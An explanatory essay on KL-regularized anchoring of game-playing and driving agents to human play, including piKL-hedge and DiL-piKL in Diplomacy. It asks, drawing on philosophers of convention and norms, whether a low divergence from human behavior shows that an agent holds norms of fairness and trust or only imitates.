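# Whether anchoring AI agents to human play instills norms or only imitates behavior

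## How agents are anchored to human play

Anchoring to human play is a method for building AI agents that pursue a reward while staying close to the way people act. Researchers fit a model to records of human decisions and freeze it; this frozen model is called the anchor policy. They then subtract from the agent's reward a penalty that grows as the agent's choices depart from the anchor policy. An agent that works under this penalty is called an anchored agent. Researchers have applied the method to chess, Go, simulated driving and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances.

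Agents anchored to human play can look considerate when they yield at intersections or help an ally. This behavior doesn't show whether the penalty makes an agent respect norms of fairness, trust and honesty, or only keeps its actions statistically close to human ones. The penalty is an exact mathematical quantity, and much of the answer depends on what it measures.

### What goes wrong with self-play

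A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A reward is a number that the designers attach to outcomes, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. In self-play, the agent trains against copies of itself, so the opposition improves whenever the agent does.

Self-play works very well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because sound self-play methods converge to a policy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average whatever the opponent does. Chess and Go programs reached superhuman strength this way without learning from any human games.

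The guarantee no longer holds once players can gain by cooperating. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both can keep left or both can keep right. The reward is the same either way, so self-play settles on one habit by an accident of training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since agents that learned to talk only among themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English. More computing power does not help, because nothing in the reward favors the habits that people happen to have. Similarly, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with no goal beyond reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side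 of the road. The mismatch can also arise between agents. In earlier Diplomacy work that Bakhtin and colleagues cite, two agents trained separately but equally well could each look very weak in a population made up of the other.

The obvious alternative is to copy people through behavioral cloning, which trains a network on pairs of a recorded situation and the action a person took in it. Training raises the probability the network gives to that action. (Formally, it minimizes the average of −ln τ(a), where τ is the network's policy and a is the person's action.) The trained network estimates what share of people in a similar situation took each action. Cornelisse and colleagues built their driving anchors from nine-second traffic scenes, 200 of which come to 30 minutes of driving. For each tenth of a second, they calculated the small displacement and turn that would carry the car from one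 logged position to the next, and trained the network to predict them.

Cloned policies tend to be weaker than the people they copy, because a network that only predicts the next move doesn't calculate ahead as strong players do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, point to a chess model that learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 and plays clearly below their level in all but the fastest games. Go models that learned from master games have not exceeded a mid-expert level.

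Bakhtin and colleagues found that agents that start from the cloned policy and improve through self-play still drift away from human ways of playing as training goes on. Anchoring counters this drift by keeping the cloned policy frozen and penalizing the agent throughout for departing from it. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had earlier used a similar penalty during training to help it explore and to preserve a variety of strategies. Jacob and colleagues used theirs because they wanted the resemblance to people for its own sake.

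### The rules of Diplomacy

Much of the evidence on anchored agents comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player game played on a map of Europe. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. Each player begins with three or four centers and one unit per center, and whoever controls 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

On each turn, every player secretly writes one order for each unit. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, convoy an army across water, or support another unit's hold or move. Then everyone reveals their orders at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally fails unless a second unit supports it. Players may support their rivals' units as well as their own, and a player can hardly win without help from rivals, although only one player can win.

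In the full game, players negotiate privately before each turn, but the rules don't make their agreements binding. A player can promise support and write an attack instead, and the partner finds out when the orders are revealed. Players use the word "stab" for an attack on someone they have been cooperating with. The agents in Jacob et al. and Bakhtin et al. play the no-press variant, which forbids talk, so players can signal their intentions only through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbor's unit that didn't need it.

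Many games end in a draw, and both groups of researchers then use sum-of-squares scoring. A player with C centers receives C² divided by the sum of the squares of everyone's centers. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centers, they score 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. If the player with 10 stabs the player with 7 and takes one center just before the game ends, the stabber's score rises from 0.228 to 0.271, a gain of 0.043. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and seven equally good players average one seventh. An anchored Diplomacy agent weighs reward, measured in these units, against its penalty.

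### The anchored objective

The penalty needs a measure of how far one policy lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln [ p(a) / q(a) ].

For each action one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and then averages these logarithms using the probabilities in p. The result, in units called nats, is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that drivers at a certain junction yield 90 percent of the time and go 10 percent of the time, while an agent does each half the time. With π for the agent's policy and τ for the human one,

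KL(π‖τ) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

Reversing the order, so that the human probabilities weight the average, gives a divergence of about 0.37. Because the divergence depends on which distribution comes first, it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Jacob and colleagues define the anchored agent's objective as

u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ),

where u(π) is the expected reward and the coefficient λ sets the price of one nat of departure. A large λ holds the agent near human play, and a small one lets reward decide.

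If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy has a simple form. Each action then has a known expected reward u(a), and the agent must choose π to maximize

Σ π(a) · u(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · ln [ π(a) / τ(a) ].

Since u(a) equals λ times the logarithm of exp(u(a)/λ), the two sums merge into one:

−λ · Σ π(a) · ln [ π(a) / ( τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) ) ].

Let Z be the sum of τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) over all actions, and let π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) / Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The objective is then λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π at all. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π and π\* coincide. Hence the best policy is π\*, or

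π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ).

The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, then rescales the results so they sum to one. In the earlier example, the stab was worth 0.043. If people in that position stab 5 percent of the time, the odds of a stab are 1 to 19. With λ = 0.1, the factor is exp(0.43), or about 1.54, so the odds become 1.54 to 19 and the agent stabs about 7.5 percent of the time.

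This has the form of Bayes' rule. The human policy acts as the prior, the agent's starting assumption about what to do, and the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence that revises it. When people are evenly split between actions, a modest difference in reward is enough to decide the agent's choice, but when they nearly always do the same thing, the reward for doing something else has to be large relative to λ. An action that has zero probability under the human policy stays at zero regardless of its reward.

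The formula considers only an action's frequency among people and its expected reward. People may avoid one order because it would betray a friend and another because it would waste a turn. If people choose each order one time in a thousand, the anchor discourages both equally, and only their expected rewards can lead the agent to treat them differently.

### Which policy comes first

Researchers differ in how they order the two policies inside the divergence. For the Diplomacy agents, the penalty is KL(π‖τ). For their driving agents, Cornelisse and colleagues use KL(τ‖π), which averages over the human probabilities. They train the agent by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They add the divergence to the training loss with λ = 0.075, measuring it in the situations the agent itself encounters.

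With KL(π‖τ), every action that the agent takes must answer for its rarity among people, and the cost grows without limit as the human probability approaches zero. With KL(τ‖π), every action that people take must keep a reasonable probability in the agent's policy. An action that people never take drops out of that average and costs the agent only the little probability it draws away from everything else. Some values for a choice between two actions, A and B:

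| People choose B | The agent chooses B | KL(π‖τ) | KL(τ‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 | 5% of the time | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 5% of the time | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| half the time | 1 time in 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| half the time | 1 time in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

In the first two rows, the agent does something people almost never do. The first measure keeps rising as the act becomes rarer in human play, while the second barely changes. In the last two rows, the agent almost never does something people do often. The first measure levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, while the second keeps rising.

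The two penalties also lead to different behavior. Suppose people choose an action once in a thousand times, it earns 0.2 more than the usual one, and λ = 0.1. Under KL(π‖τ), the solution already derived has the agent take the rare action about 0.7 percent of the time. Under KL(τ‖π), the best policy is instead π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (μ − u(a)), where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and the agent takes the rare action about half the time. It would still do so about half the time if people never took that action at all. In driving, the second penalty keeps the agent yielding some of the time, because human drivers do, but it does little to prevent a maneuver that no human driver would attempt. Preventing such maneuvers depends mostly on the reward, which includes −1 for crashing.

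Jacob and colleagues used both directions of the KL penalty. In chess and Go they used a standard tree search, which in effect penalizes KL(τ‖π). Their Diplomacy algorithm uses KL(π‖τ) because it was easier to analyze and program. They report that the exact form of the penalty was not critical for their purposes, which were playing strength and predicting human moves. But both are averages over ordinary positions, where a one-in-a-thousand action has almost no weight. The choice of direction could matter much more for a norm against a rare and serious act.

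### piKL-hedge

The formula for π\* assumes that the other players keep their strategies fixed. But in Diplomacy, how good a move is depends on what six other players order on the same turn, and their orders depend on what they expect everyone else to do. Jacob and colleagues handle this with an algorithm called policy-regularized hedge, or piKL-hedge. It extends hedge, a much older method in which each player repeatedly shifts probability toward the actions that would have done well so far.

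On each turn of the game the agent goes through the following procedure before it writes any orders.

1. It draws up a short list of actions for each of the seven players. An action here is a complete set of orders, one for each of the player's units, and with about 26 valid orders per unit there are far too many combinations to examine. So the agent samples up to 30 of the likeliest from the cloned human policy.
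2. It treats the turn as a small game of its own. For any combination of the seven players' actions, a second network, trained on human games, estimates the final score that each player can expect from the resulting position.
3. It simulates the turn 512 times. In every round each player, the agent included, has a current policy over its list and samples one action from it.
4. After each round it works out, for each player, what every action on that player's list would have earned against the actions that the others just sampled. It keeps a running average of these figures, Q(a), and updates the policies.
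5. At the end it averages its own policies over all the rounds and draws its actual orders from the average.

The human anchor enters twice, in the lists of step 1 and in the update of step 4. Bakhtin and colleagues write the update as

π(a) ∝ exp { [ Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a) ] / ( κ + λ ) }.

κ is a temperature that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. It keeps the early policies from reacting too sharply to a few samples. When κ equals λ, the policy is proportional to the square root of τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which is a flattened version of the solution for fixed partners. As κ approaches zero, the flattening disappears, leaving τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the earlier formula with u(a) replaced by the average reward against the simulated players. When λ is zero, the human policy drops out and the update becomes ordinary hedge.

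The simulated players all follow the same rule, so the agent predicts that the others will act like the cloned policy, adjusted toward actions with higher rewards. In practice, this means it expects them to play like people who make fewer blunders. If the anchor is a uniform distribution, with no human data in it, the procedure reduces to quantal response equilibrium, a standard economic model in which players make mistakes, but make larger ones less often.

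In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies provably approach a Nash equilibrium of the game with the penalties included, where neither player could do better by changing only their own policy. For a game with seven players, the guarantee is weaker, only that no player could have done much better, on average over the rounds, by using any other single policy throughout.

Jacob and colleagues also show that, in the long run, the agent's distance from the anchor, KL(π‖τ), is at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. The agent could always copy the human policy and incur no penalty, so its penalty never exceeds the reward it gains by departing from that policy. But the bound is loose. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.1 the bound is 10 nats, and an agent that always chose an action people choose once in 22,000 times would still fall within it. The theorem also limits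 only the total amount of departure, regardless of whether the agent departs from human play with a clever opening or a betrayal.

### DiL-piKL

In piKL-hedge, a single λ describes how closely the other players stick to human habits and also sets how closely the agent does. Bakhtin and colleagues separated the two in an extension called distributional-lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), which performed better in practice.

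The procedure is the same except that before each simulated round, every player draws a λ at random from 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, with equal chances, and uses it in the update. Each value represents a type of player, from one who stays close to the cloned policy (λ = 10⁻¹) to one who pursues nearly every advantage (λ = 10⁻⁴). The mixture accounts for the differences in style and skill among the people around the board, and for the fact that nobody can tell in advance which type each person is.

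The simulation also draws the agent's own λ from the full range. The designers know the agent's type, but the other players don't, so they will respond to it as if it could be any type. After the simulation, the agent plays only the policy for λ = 10⁻⁴.

The first turn is an exception. The simulated players draw from 10⁻², 10⁻¹·⁵, 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁰·⁵, and the agent plays at 10⁻², so that its openings are more varied and closer to those people choose.

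Separating the two coefficients also shows how anchoring relates to the alternatives. If everyone, including the agent, has a very large λ, the result is behavioral cloning. If everyone has a λ of zero, the result is the kind of equilibrium that unanchored self-play is meant to find. If the others have a very large λ and the agent's is zero, the agent plays a best response to the cloned policy, choosing what would work best if people acted exactly as the records predict. DiL-piKL lies between these three cases and is closest to the last.

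Bakhtin and colleagues also use the algorithm in training. Their agent, Diplodocus, plays games against itself in which DiL-piKL computes the policies on every turn. The outcomes train two networks, one that estimates how good a position is and one that proposes the short lists of actions. The cloned anchor stays frozen throughout. The researchers trained two versions of Diplodocus, one with players at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ and the other with players at 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, and both did very well in a tournament against people.

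After the first turn, anchoring has very little direct effect on Diplodocus's own choices. Suppose that people choose one action 999 times in 1,000 and another once. At λ = 10⁻⁴, the agent is indifferent between them when the rare one earns 0.0007 more, about a sixtieth of what the one-center stab was worth. A penalty that small matters little unless the options are nearly tied. Human habits still shape the agent's play, but mainly through the actions its network has learned to propose, its estimates of what a position is worth among human-like players, and its forecast of how the other six players will respond.

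## What separates holding a norm from matching behavior

Suppose two Diplomacy players, Italy and Austria, have cooperated for several turns. Austria has sent its units east and left Trieste, one of its supply centers, empty. Italy has an army in neighboring Venice that could take it unopposed. Italy orders the army elsewhere, and the alliance continues.

The orders show that Italy left Trieste alone, but not why. Italy may have done so because players in its position usually do, because it feared what Austria would do next, or because it thought robbing an ally was wrong. Philosophers who study conventions and norms have drawn distinctions that help separate these possibilities.

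### Regularities, conventions and social norms

A behavioral regularity is a pattern in what people do. If 95 percent of Italian players leave an allied Austria's empty center alone, that is a regularity, whatever their reasons. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of people wearing coats in Pittsburgh in winter. They expect one another to wear coats, but the expectation doesn't influence anyone's choice, because the cold is reason enough.

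A convention does depend on expectations. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard definition in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity R is a convention in a group that repeatedly faces some situation if five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
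2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with R, would have served in the same way, since everyone would prefer that all follow it if at least all but one did.

The conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows they hold, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions. Keeping to one side of the road fits the definition well, since nobody wants to be the only driver on the other side. Unneeded support orders work similarly in no-press Diplomacy, where they signal goodwill. A different order could have come to mean the same thing, but a player who invents a private signal won't be understood.

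Leaving Trieste alone doesn't fit the definition as easily. If Austria keeps the peace and Italy cares only about its score on this turn, Italy would rather break the pattern than follow it. Bicchieri illustrates such situations with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

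Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules that apply in situations like this one, where interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they must believe enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some members the normative expectation is sufficient. Others conform only if they also believe people may reward or punish them.

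The norm changes how its followers rank the outcomes. In Bicchieri's model, a follower likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperative partner, and finally being cheated. Between two followers, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem in which each wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect otherwise. Another player in the same game may still face the original dilemma.

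Some shared norms can require a party to give up something it could safely take. Bicchieri's social norms are often of this kind, because they can go against material self-interest even when nobody is in a position to punish. For example, a norm of sparing an ally's centers requires Italy to leave Austria's centers alone even when Austria could not hit back. A reward-seeking agent has a reason to break such a norm whenever it can do so safely. Conventions don't require this sacrifice, and the agent already has a reason to keep one if it expects others to.

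A norm can also exist with hardly any visible compliance. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and be owed a favor, and they hunted alone to avoid sharing the catch. Norms of reciprocity and sharing shaped all this behavior, but an observer would rarely have seen anyone reciprocate or share, and a network trained to predict the Ik's actions would learn to hunt alone.

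Prohibitions raise a related difficulty because when people obey one, the forbidden act is missing from the records. Bicchieri points out that this absence alone can't show whether people avoid the act because of a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) likewise concludes that a norm is more than a recurrent pattern of behavior, and also more than a belief about what people ought to do, since people often act against such beliefs.

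### Habits and rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a group can share a habit without anyone objecting when a member departs from it. If the group has a rule, its members treat a departure as a fault, criticize the person responsible, and regard the criticism as justified. Hart called this the internal aspect of rules. According to lecture notes on Hart from MIT OpenCourseWare, people who see themselves as bound by a rule treat it as a reason to obey or to apply sanctions. Pettit (2018), in *Social Norms and the Internal Point of View*, stresses that people who take Hart's internal point of view abide by the rules willingly, whereas a detached person may merely submit to them.

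Hart compared someone who ignores this internal aspect to an observer at a traffic light who reports only that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. The report may be accurate, but drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and to blame anyone who doesn't. Behavioral cloning trains a network to predict what people will do, as the observer does.

### Why Italy might leave Trieste alone

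Imitation is one of three explanations of Italy's restraint that matter for anchored agents. Under this explanation, Italy spares Trieste because people in similar positions usually did. If the records had shown them marching in, Italy would have too.

In strategic compliance, Italy spares Trieste because it predicts that it would lose more by stabbing Austria than the center is worth. Austria might bring its units home and attack, or the other players might stop trusting Italy. Self-interest can sustain a good deal of cooperation this way. The economist Robert Sugden, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people who meet repeatedly with no fixed end in sight can develop a convention of cooperating for as long as their partner does.

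If Italy holds the norm, it accepts that an ally may rightly expect it to keep out of Trieste, which gives it a reason to stay out even if a stab would go unpunished. Bicchieri's definition of a norm follower is broader and includes three motives for conforming: fear of punishment, a wish to please others, and acceptance that others' expectations are legitimate. Fear and the wish to please no longer motivate people when nobody can see who did what, so a norm survives there only if enough people accept it as legitimate.

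A player can hold a norm without following it in every case. Social norms in Bicchieri's sense bind people only while they expect others to comply, so an Italian player who held the norm might well take Trieste if Austria had already raided Venice. Bicchieri contrasts social norms with moral norms, such as the one against killing, where other people's violations are not a good reason to join in.

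The motives can also combine. An anchored agent's objective includes imitation through the frozen model of human play, and strategic compliance through the reward, because the expected reward of a stab includes the losses from retaliation. The objective has no separate term for a held norm. One could enter through the human model, if a network trained to predict people had learned it, or through the reward, if the designers wrote it there.

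### What a low penalty can show

The main argument against reading norms into an anchored agent's behavior has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The KL penalty depends only on the probabilities that the agent and the human model give to each action.
2. Different motives can produce the same probabilities in the situations where researchers measure them.
3. A low penalty in those situations therefore cannot show which motive lies behind the agent's choices.

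The first premise follows from the formula for KL divergence, which contains no other quantities. To illustrate the second with human players, suppose that one Italian player in twenty always takes an ally's empty center and the other nineteen never do. The records would show a stab rate of 5 percent, as they would if every player stabbed one time in twenty. An agent that stabs 5 percent of the time matches either population exactly and receives no penalty, although at most one of them contains players who reliably spare their allies.

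Players with different motives can also behave the same way for a time. Bicchieri notes that a selfish but forward-looking player may cooperate for a while in a game with a limited number of rounds. Until the player defects, a partner cannot tell them from a true cooperator.

Bicchieri argues that motives affect what people do when the situation changes, and that experiments can show this, even though we observe only behavior in people too. She is replying to economists, who often treat a preference as no more than a summary of someone's choices and so see little sense in asking about the motive behind it. A pure altruist, for example, will go on cooperating after learning that the other player has defected. To separate kindness from norm-following, she proposes a forced choice in which one player must cheat and the other must be cheated. A kind person would rather be cheated, as long as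 the loss is modest, while someone who merely follows a norm of mutual cooperation has no reason to volunteer for it.

The argument concerns a single statistic, measured over a limited range of situations, so it leaves open that behavior can sometimes reveal a motive. People also use more than statistics to judge one another. Italy's human partner can ask for an explanation, and can assume that someone with a similar upbringing who acts the same way probably has similar reasons. That assumption is much weaker for an agent built to match human probabilities.

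Measuring the penalty in enough situations would reveal the difference. An agent that always stabbed on the last turn, when people did not, would show a large divergence there. But someone has to place the agent in the revealing situations, and the human model has to be right about what people would do in them. The model has few records to learn from for situations that people seldom reach.

### Tests that separate the motives

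If motives lead to different behavior in new cases, researchers can construct those cases. For each motive, the table shows how an agent acting on that motive alone would be expected to behave when one feature of the Trieste example changes.

| What changes | Imitation | Strategic compliance | Held norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trieste becomes more valuable | Italy spares it as often as before, unless the records show people responding to its value | Italy takes it once the gain exceeds the expected cost of retaliation | Italy holds out longer, though perhaps not at any price |
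| Austria can no longer retaliate | Italy does what people did in positions that look similar | Italy takes it | Italy spares it |
| The map is new but the alliance is the same | Italy's restraint may disappear | Italy works out the likely retaliation again | Italy spares the ally's center |
| Turkey robs its own ally, Russia | Italy reacts as people usually did | Italy reacts if it stands to gain | Italy may punish Turkey at some cost to itself |

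Animal researchers have long measured motivation by raising the effort needed to earn a reward. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, describe experiments in which an animal must respond 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times for each reward, until it gives up. The point where it stops indicates how motivated it is. They apply the idea to a charity volunteer who may be there only to impress a date. If the date leaves and the volunteer goes home at once, the motive is fairly clear. A sincere volunteer would also give up if the shifts became long enough, so the useful measure is how quickly the help declines as the shifts get longer.

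However, an agent that persists in a behavior may be following a norm or only a habit. Animal researchers distinguish purposive actions from habits by making the reward less valuable, which stops the purposive action but not the habit. An agent that only imitates could thus seem very principled, because it doesn't respond to disadvantages at all. Mao and colleagues therefore require a comparison with morally neutral behavior. An agent should give up neutral habits when they become disadvantageous, but continue to help.

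Researchers could remove the chance of retaliation by telling Italy that the game will end after the current turn. Bicchieri gives the everyday example of a customer who tips at a roadside diner and will probably never see the waiter again. If an imitating agent's network receives no information about when the game ends, the agent will play the last turn like any other and may spare Trieste for that reason alone. Researchers would also have to ask the players first whether their norm covers the last turn. Some groups may regard a last-turn stab as fair play, in which case a player who holds the group's norm can take Trieste without breaking it.

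The surface test changes features that shouldn't matter and keeps those that should. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart considers a child who watches a man take off his hat in church. To copy him correctly, the child has to work out which details matter, such as whether the hat must come off slowly or go under the seat. The child relies on a sense of what adults care about and what kind of occasion it is. Similarly, a model trained on Diplomacy records may have learned to spare an ally's undefended center, or only that an army in Venice seldom enters Trieste in spring. Testing the model on a redrawn map would show which it learned. So would keeping the map the same but having Austria agree to hand over Trieste, because an Italian player who holds the norm could then take the center without violating it.

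People aren't perfectly consistent in such tests either. Bicchieri reviews studies in which people were more likely to help in a familiar environment or when a woman asked, and less likely to intervene in an emergency when other bystanders were present. An agent could therefore hold a norm and still fail some tests when surface details change, so the fair comparison is with how people respond to the same change.

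Sanctioning comes closest to Hart's idea of a rule as a standard for criticism. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as group rules that typically appear as regularities maintained by social sanctions and pressure. *Normativity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists enforcing norms, along with representing and following them, among the things the field studies. In a Diplomacy game where players can't talk, Italy could express disapproval by helping Russia recover a center that Turkey had taken.

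Punishing a norm violation is stronger evidence of holding the norm when it requires a sacrifice. Pettit argues that even people too selfish to follow a norm unprompted can enforce it without deliberate effort, because it can be enough for them to notice how someone behaves and for that person to see them noticing. If so, a mild reaction from Italy is weak evidence that it holds a norm. Giving up one of its own centers to help Russia would be stronger evidence, particularly late in the game, when a reputation for punishing traitors is worth little. Even then, Italy might be copying human players who punish.

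### The fruit-picking experiment

Mao and colleagues tried the cost test on agents trained by reinforcement learning. They adapted a simulated world from the Melting Pot collection and drew on studies of toddlers, who will sometimes put aside a fun toy to fetch something for an adult.

In the simulation, a tall agent and a short agent gather red and yellow fruit from trees and shrubs. The tall agent can reach all the fruit and digest both colors, but cannot tell the colors apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It cannot reach into trees, cannot tell trees from shrubs, and manages to pick fruit from a shrub only 30 percent of the time. It therefore needs help from the tall agent, which does not need it in return, and must show which fruit it wants. The researchers counted a helping event whenever the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked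 and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

The researchers used a strip of desert to control how much eating time a tall agent lost by helping. Yellow fruit grew on one side, red fruit on the other, and nothing in between. The agent could not eat while crossing, and a wider desert took longer to cross. During training, the desert was 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 squares wide. The test used even widths from 0 to 20. The agents had seen none of these except 0, and those above 15 were outside the training range. The researchers did not retrain the agents between conditions, so any adjustment had to come from the memory built into each agent's network.

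The tall agents had different motives by design. Each received a reward for eating fruit, minus a penalty for getting ahead of its partner:

r′ = r − β · max(R_tall − R_short, 0).

Here r is the tall agent's reward at that moment, and R_tall and R_short are running totals of each agent's rewards, which count for less the older they are. The coefficient β sets how heavily the tall agent is penalized for being ahead. The researchers trained agent A with β = 0.75, agent B with 0.5 and agent C with 0.25. The short agents maximized only their own fruit.

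The agents helped less as a wider desert made helping harder. Agent A consistently helped more than agent B as the difficulty rose, and agent C stopped helping once there was added difficulty. This order matches the strength of the preference the researchers built into each agent, which suggests that the test can detect a difference in motivation from behavior alone.

Mao and colleagues' results don't yet show that any of the agents helped for a moral reason. They had not run the comparison with a neutral behavior, and they say that without it they can conclude nothing about the agents' moral cognition. Agent A might be less flexible than agent C in everything it does. They also doubt that their agents would behave differently if the short agent disappeared. A dislike of being ahead is not a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because it doesn't depend on what the agent expects others to do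 or to demand of it.

None of these agents had a human anchor, but the neutral comparison would be especially useful for agents that have one, because the penalty does not distinguish a betrayal from a harmless oddity that people choose equally often. Suppose that people in Italy's position make each of these moves 5 percent of the time, and that all orders are at first equally rewarding. If either move becomes worth 0.1 more, an anchored agent with λ = 0.1 and fixed partners raises that move's probability to about 12.5 percent. The agent could respond differently to the two moves only if the human model's own probabilities changed, because it had learned that people resist the temptation to betray an ally more than the temptation to try something odd.

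### What human-likeness scores leave out

Researchers usually measure human-likeness by move-prediction accuracy, the share of recorded decisions in which the model's most probable action is the one the person took. This is a sensible measure of how well a model captures ordinary play. But few decisions in ordinary play test a norm, so those that do have very little effect on the average.

If one move in a hundred decides whether an alliance survives, a model that gets all of those moves wrong loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, and a small advantage on other moves can hide the loss. If 100 of 10,000 recorded decisions involve an ally's undefended center, a model that is right 60 percent of the time on every kind of decision scores 60 percent. A model that is right on 61 percent of the ordinary decisions but wrong on all 100 of the others scores 60.4 percent, so it looks slightly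 more human.

Average divergence has a similar weakness. If people stab 5 percent of the time in those 100 positions and an agent always does, KL(π‖τ) is about 3 nats in each of them. Together, those positions add only 0.03 nats to the average over all 10,000 decisions.

Accuracy also ignores how confident a model is. A model that gives a 95 percent chance that Italy spares Trieste gets the same credit as one that gives a 51 percent chance, because both make the same prediction. If both sample their moves from these probabilities, the first stabs 5 percent of the time and the second 49 percent. Conversely, a model that predicts Italy's army will stay in Venice is marked wrong if the person moved it to Tyrolia, although both orders leave Trieste alone.

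Reporting the 100 alliance decisions separately would help, but the sample is small. With five stabs in 100 positions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 2 to 11 percent. To measure the rate more precisely, and to see whether it changes when Austria can no longer retaliate, researchers would have to set up many such positions and have both people and agents play them.

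## Conventions that anchored agents keep when they play with people

Conventions should be the easiest human standards for an anchored agent to keep, because following one has no downside once everyone else does. Researchers have tested anchored agents with live partners in Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, and with recorded drivers in simulated traffic. The agents mostly fit in well, but it is harder to tell why, because some of the same behavior appears in agents that learned only to predict how people would respond, or that used no human data.

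### How human data selects a convention

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) treats a convention as one of several Nash equilibria of the same game, such as everyone keeping left or everyone keeping right. Self-play can settle on either. Human data shows which one people use, and the agent then keeps to it out of self-interest.

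In a simple driving game, the anchor only has to tip the agents toward one side of the road. Two drivers meet, and each earns 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. People keep right 95 percent of the time, and the penalty for departing from human play has weight λ = 0.1. If the agents start by choosing sides at random, both sides earn the same, so the first update copies the human policy. Each agent now faces a partner who keeps right 95 percent of the time, so keeping right earns 0.9 more than keeping left. The next update therefore multiplies the odds of keeping right by exp(9), or about 8,100, raising them from 19:1 to about 154,000:1. If the designers then removed the penalty, neither agent would gain by switching sides.

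The anchor has much less effect on a habit that has already formed. If both agents start by keeping left almost every time, keeping right earns about 1 less than keeping left, and by the same calculation they keep right less than once in 1,000 meetings. In this example, keeping left stays stable unless λ exceeds about 0.16. Human data therefore has most of its effect early in training, before the agents settle on a convention.

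The argument depends on people already being in an equilibrium, so it does not cover norms that require a sacrifice, such as sparing an ally's empty center. In those cases, only the penalty or the prospect of retaliation keeps the agent following the human habit.

### Observationally augmented self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich gave an early demonstration of the argument. They imagined an agent that trains in simulation and then joins a group with settled conventions, having seen only a small sample of the group's actions. Complex games have too many policies to list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the sample most likely, so they trained agents by self-play and added a second objective, the sum of ln π(a) over the recorded actions, weighted by λ. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, has no frozen anchor policy, and the added objective applies only in the recorded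 situations.

They also proved a theorem about a simpler learning process in which two players take turns switching to whatever works best against the other. The process starts from a random policy, except that in each recorded situation the player begins with the recorded action. The theorem covers games where this process always converges and where a partner who moves closer to a convention makes that convention more attractive. In these games, recorded actions never remove a starting point that would have led to the group's convention, and the right recordings add new starting points that lead to it.

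Forcing agents to match the recordings throughout training can backfire by creating stable outcomes that the original game lacks. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that chose the same. The only stable outcomes are all A and all B. But if one agent must always choose A, it is also stable for the other four to choose B. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that designers can avoid this by letting λ, the weight on matching the recordings, fall to zero during training, although a fixed λ of 1 did not cause this problem in their own experiments.

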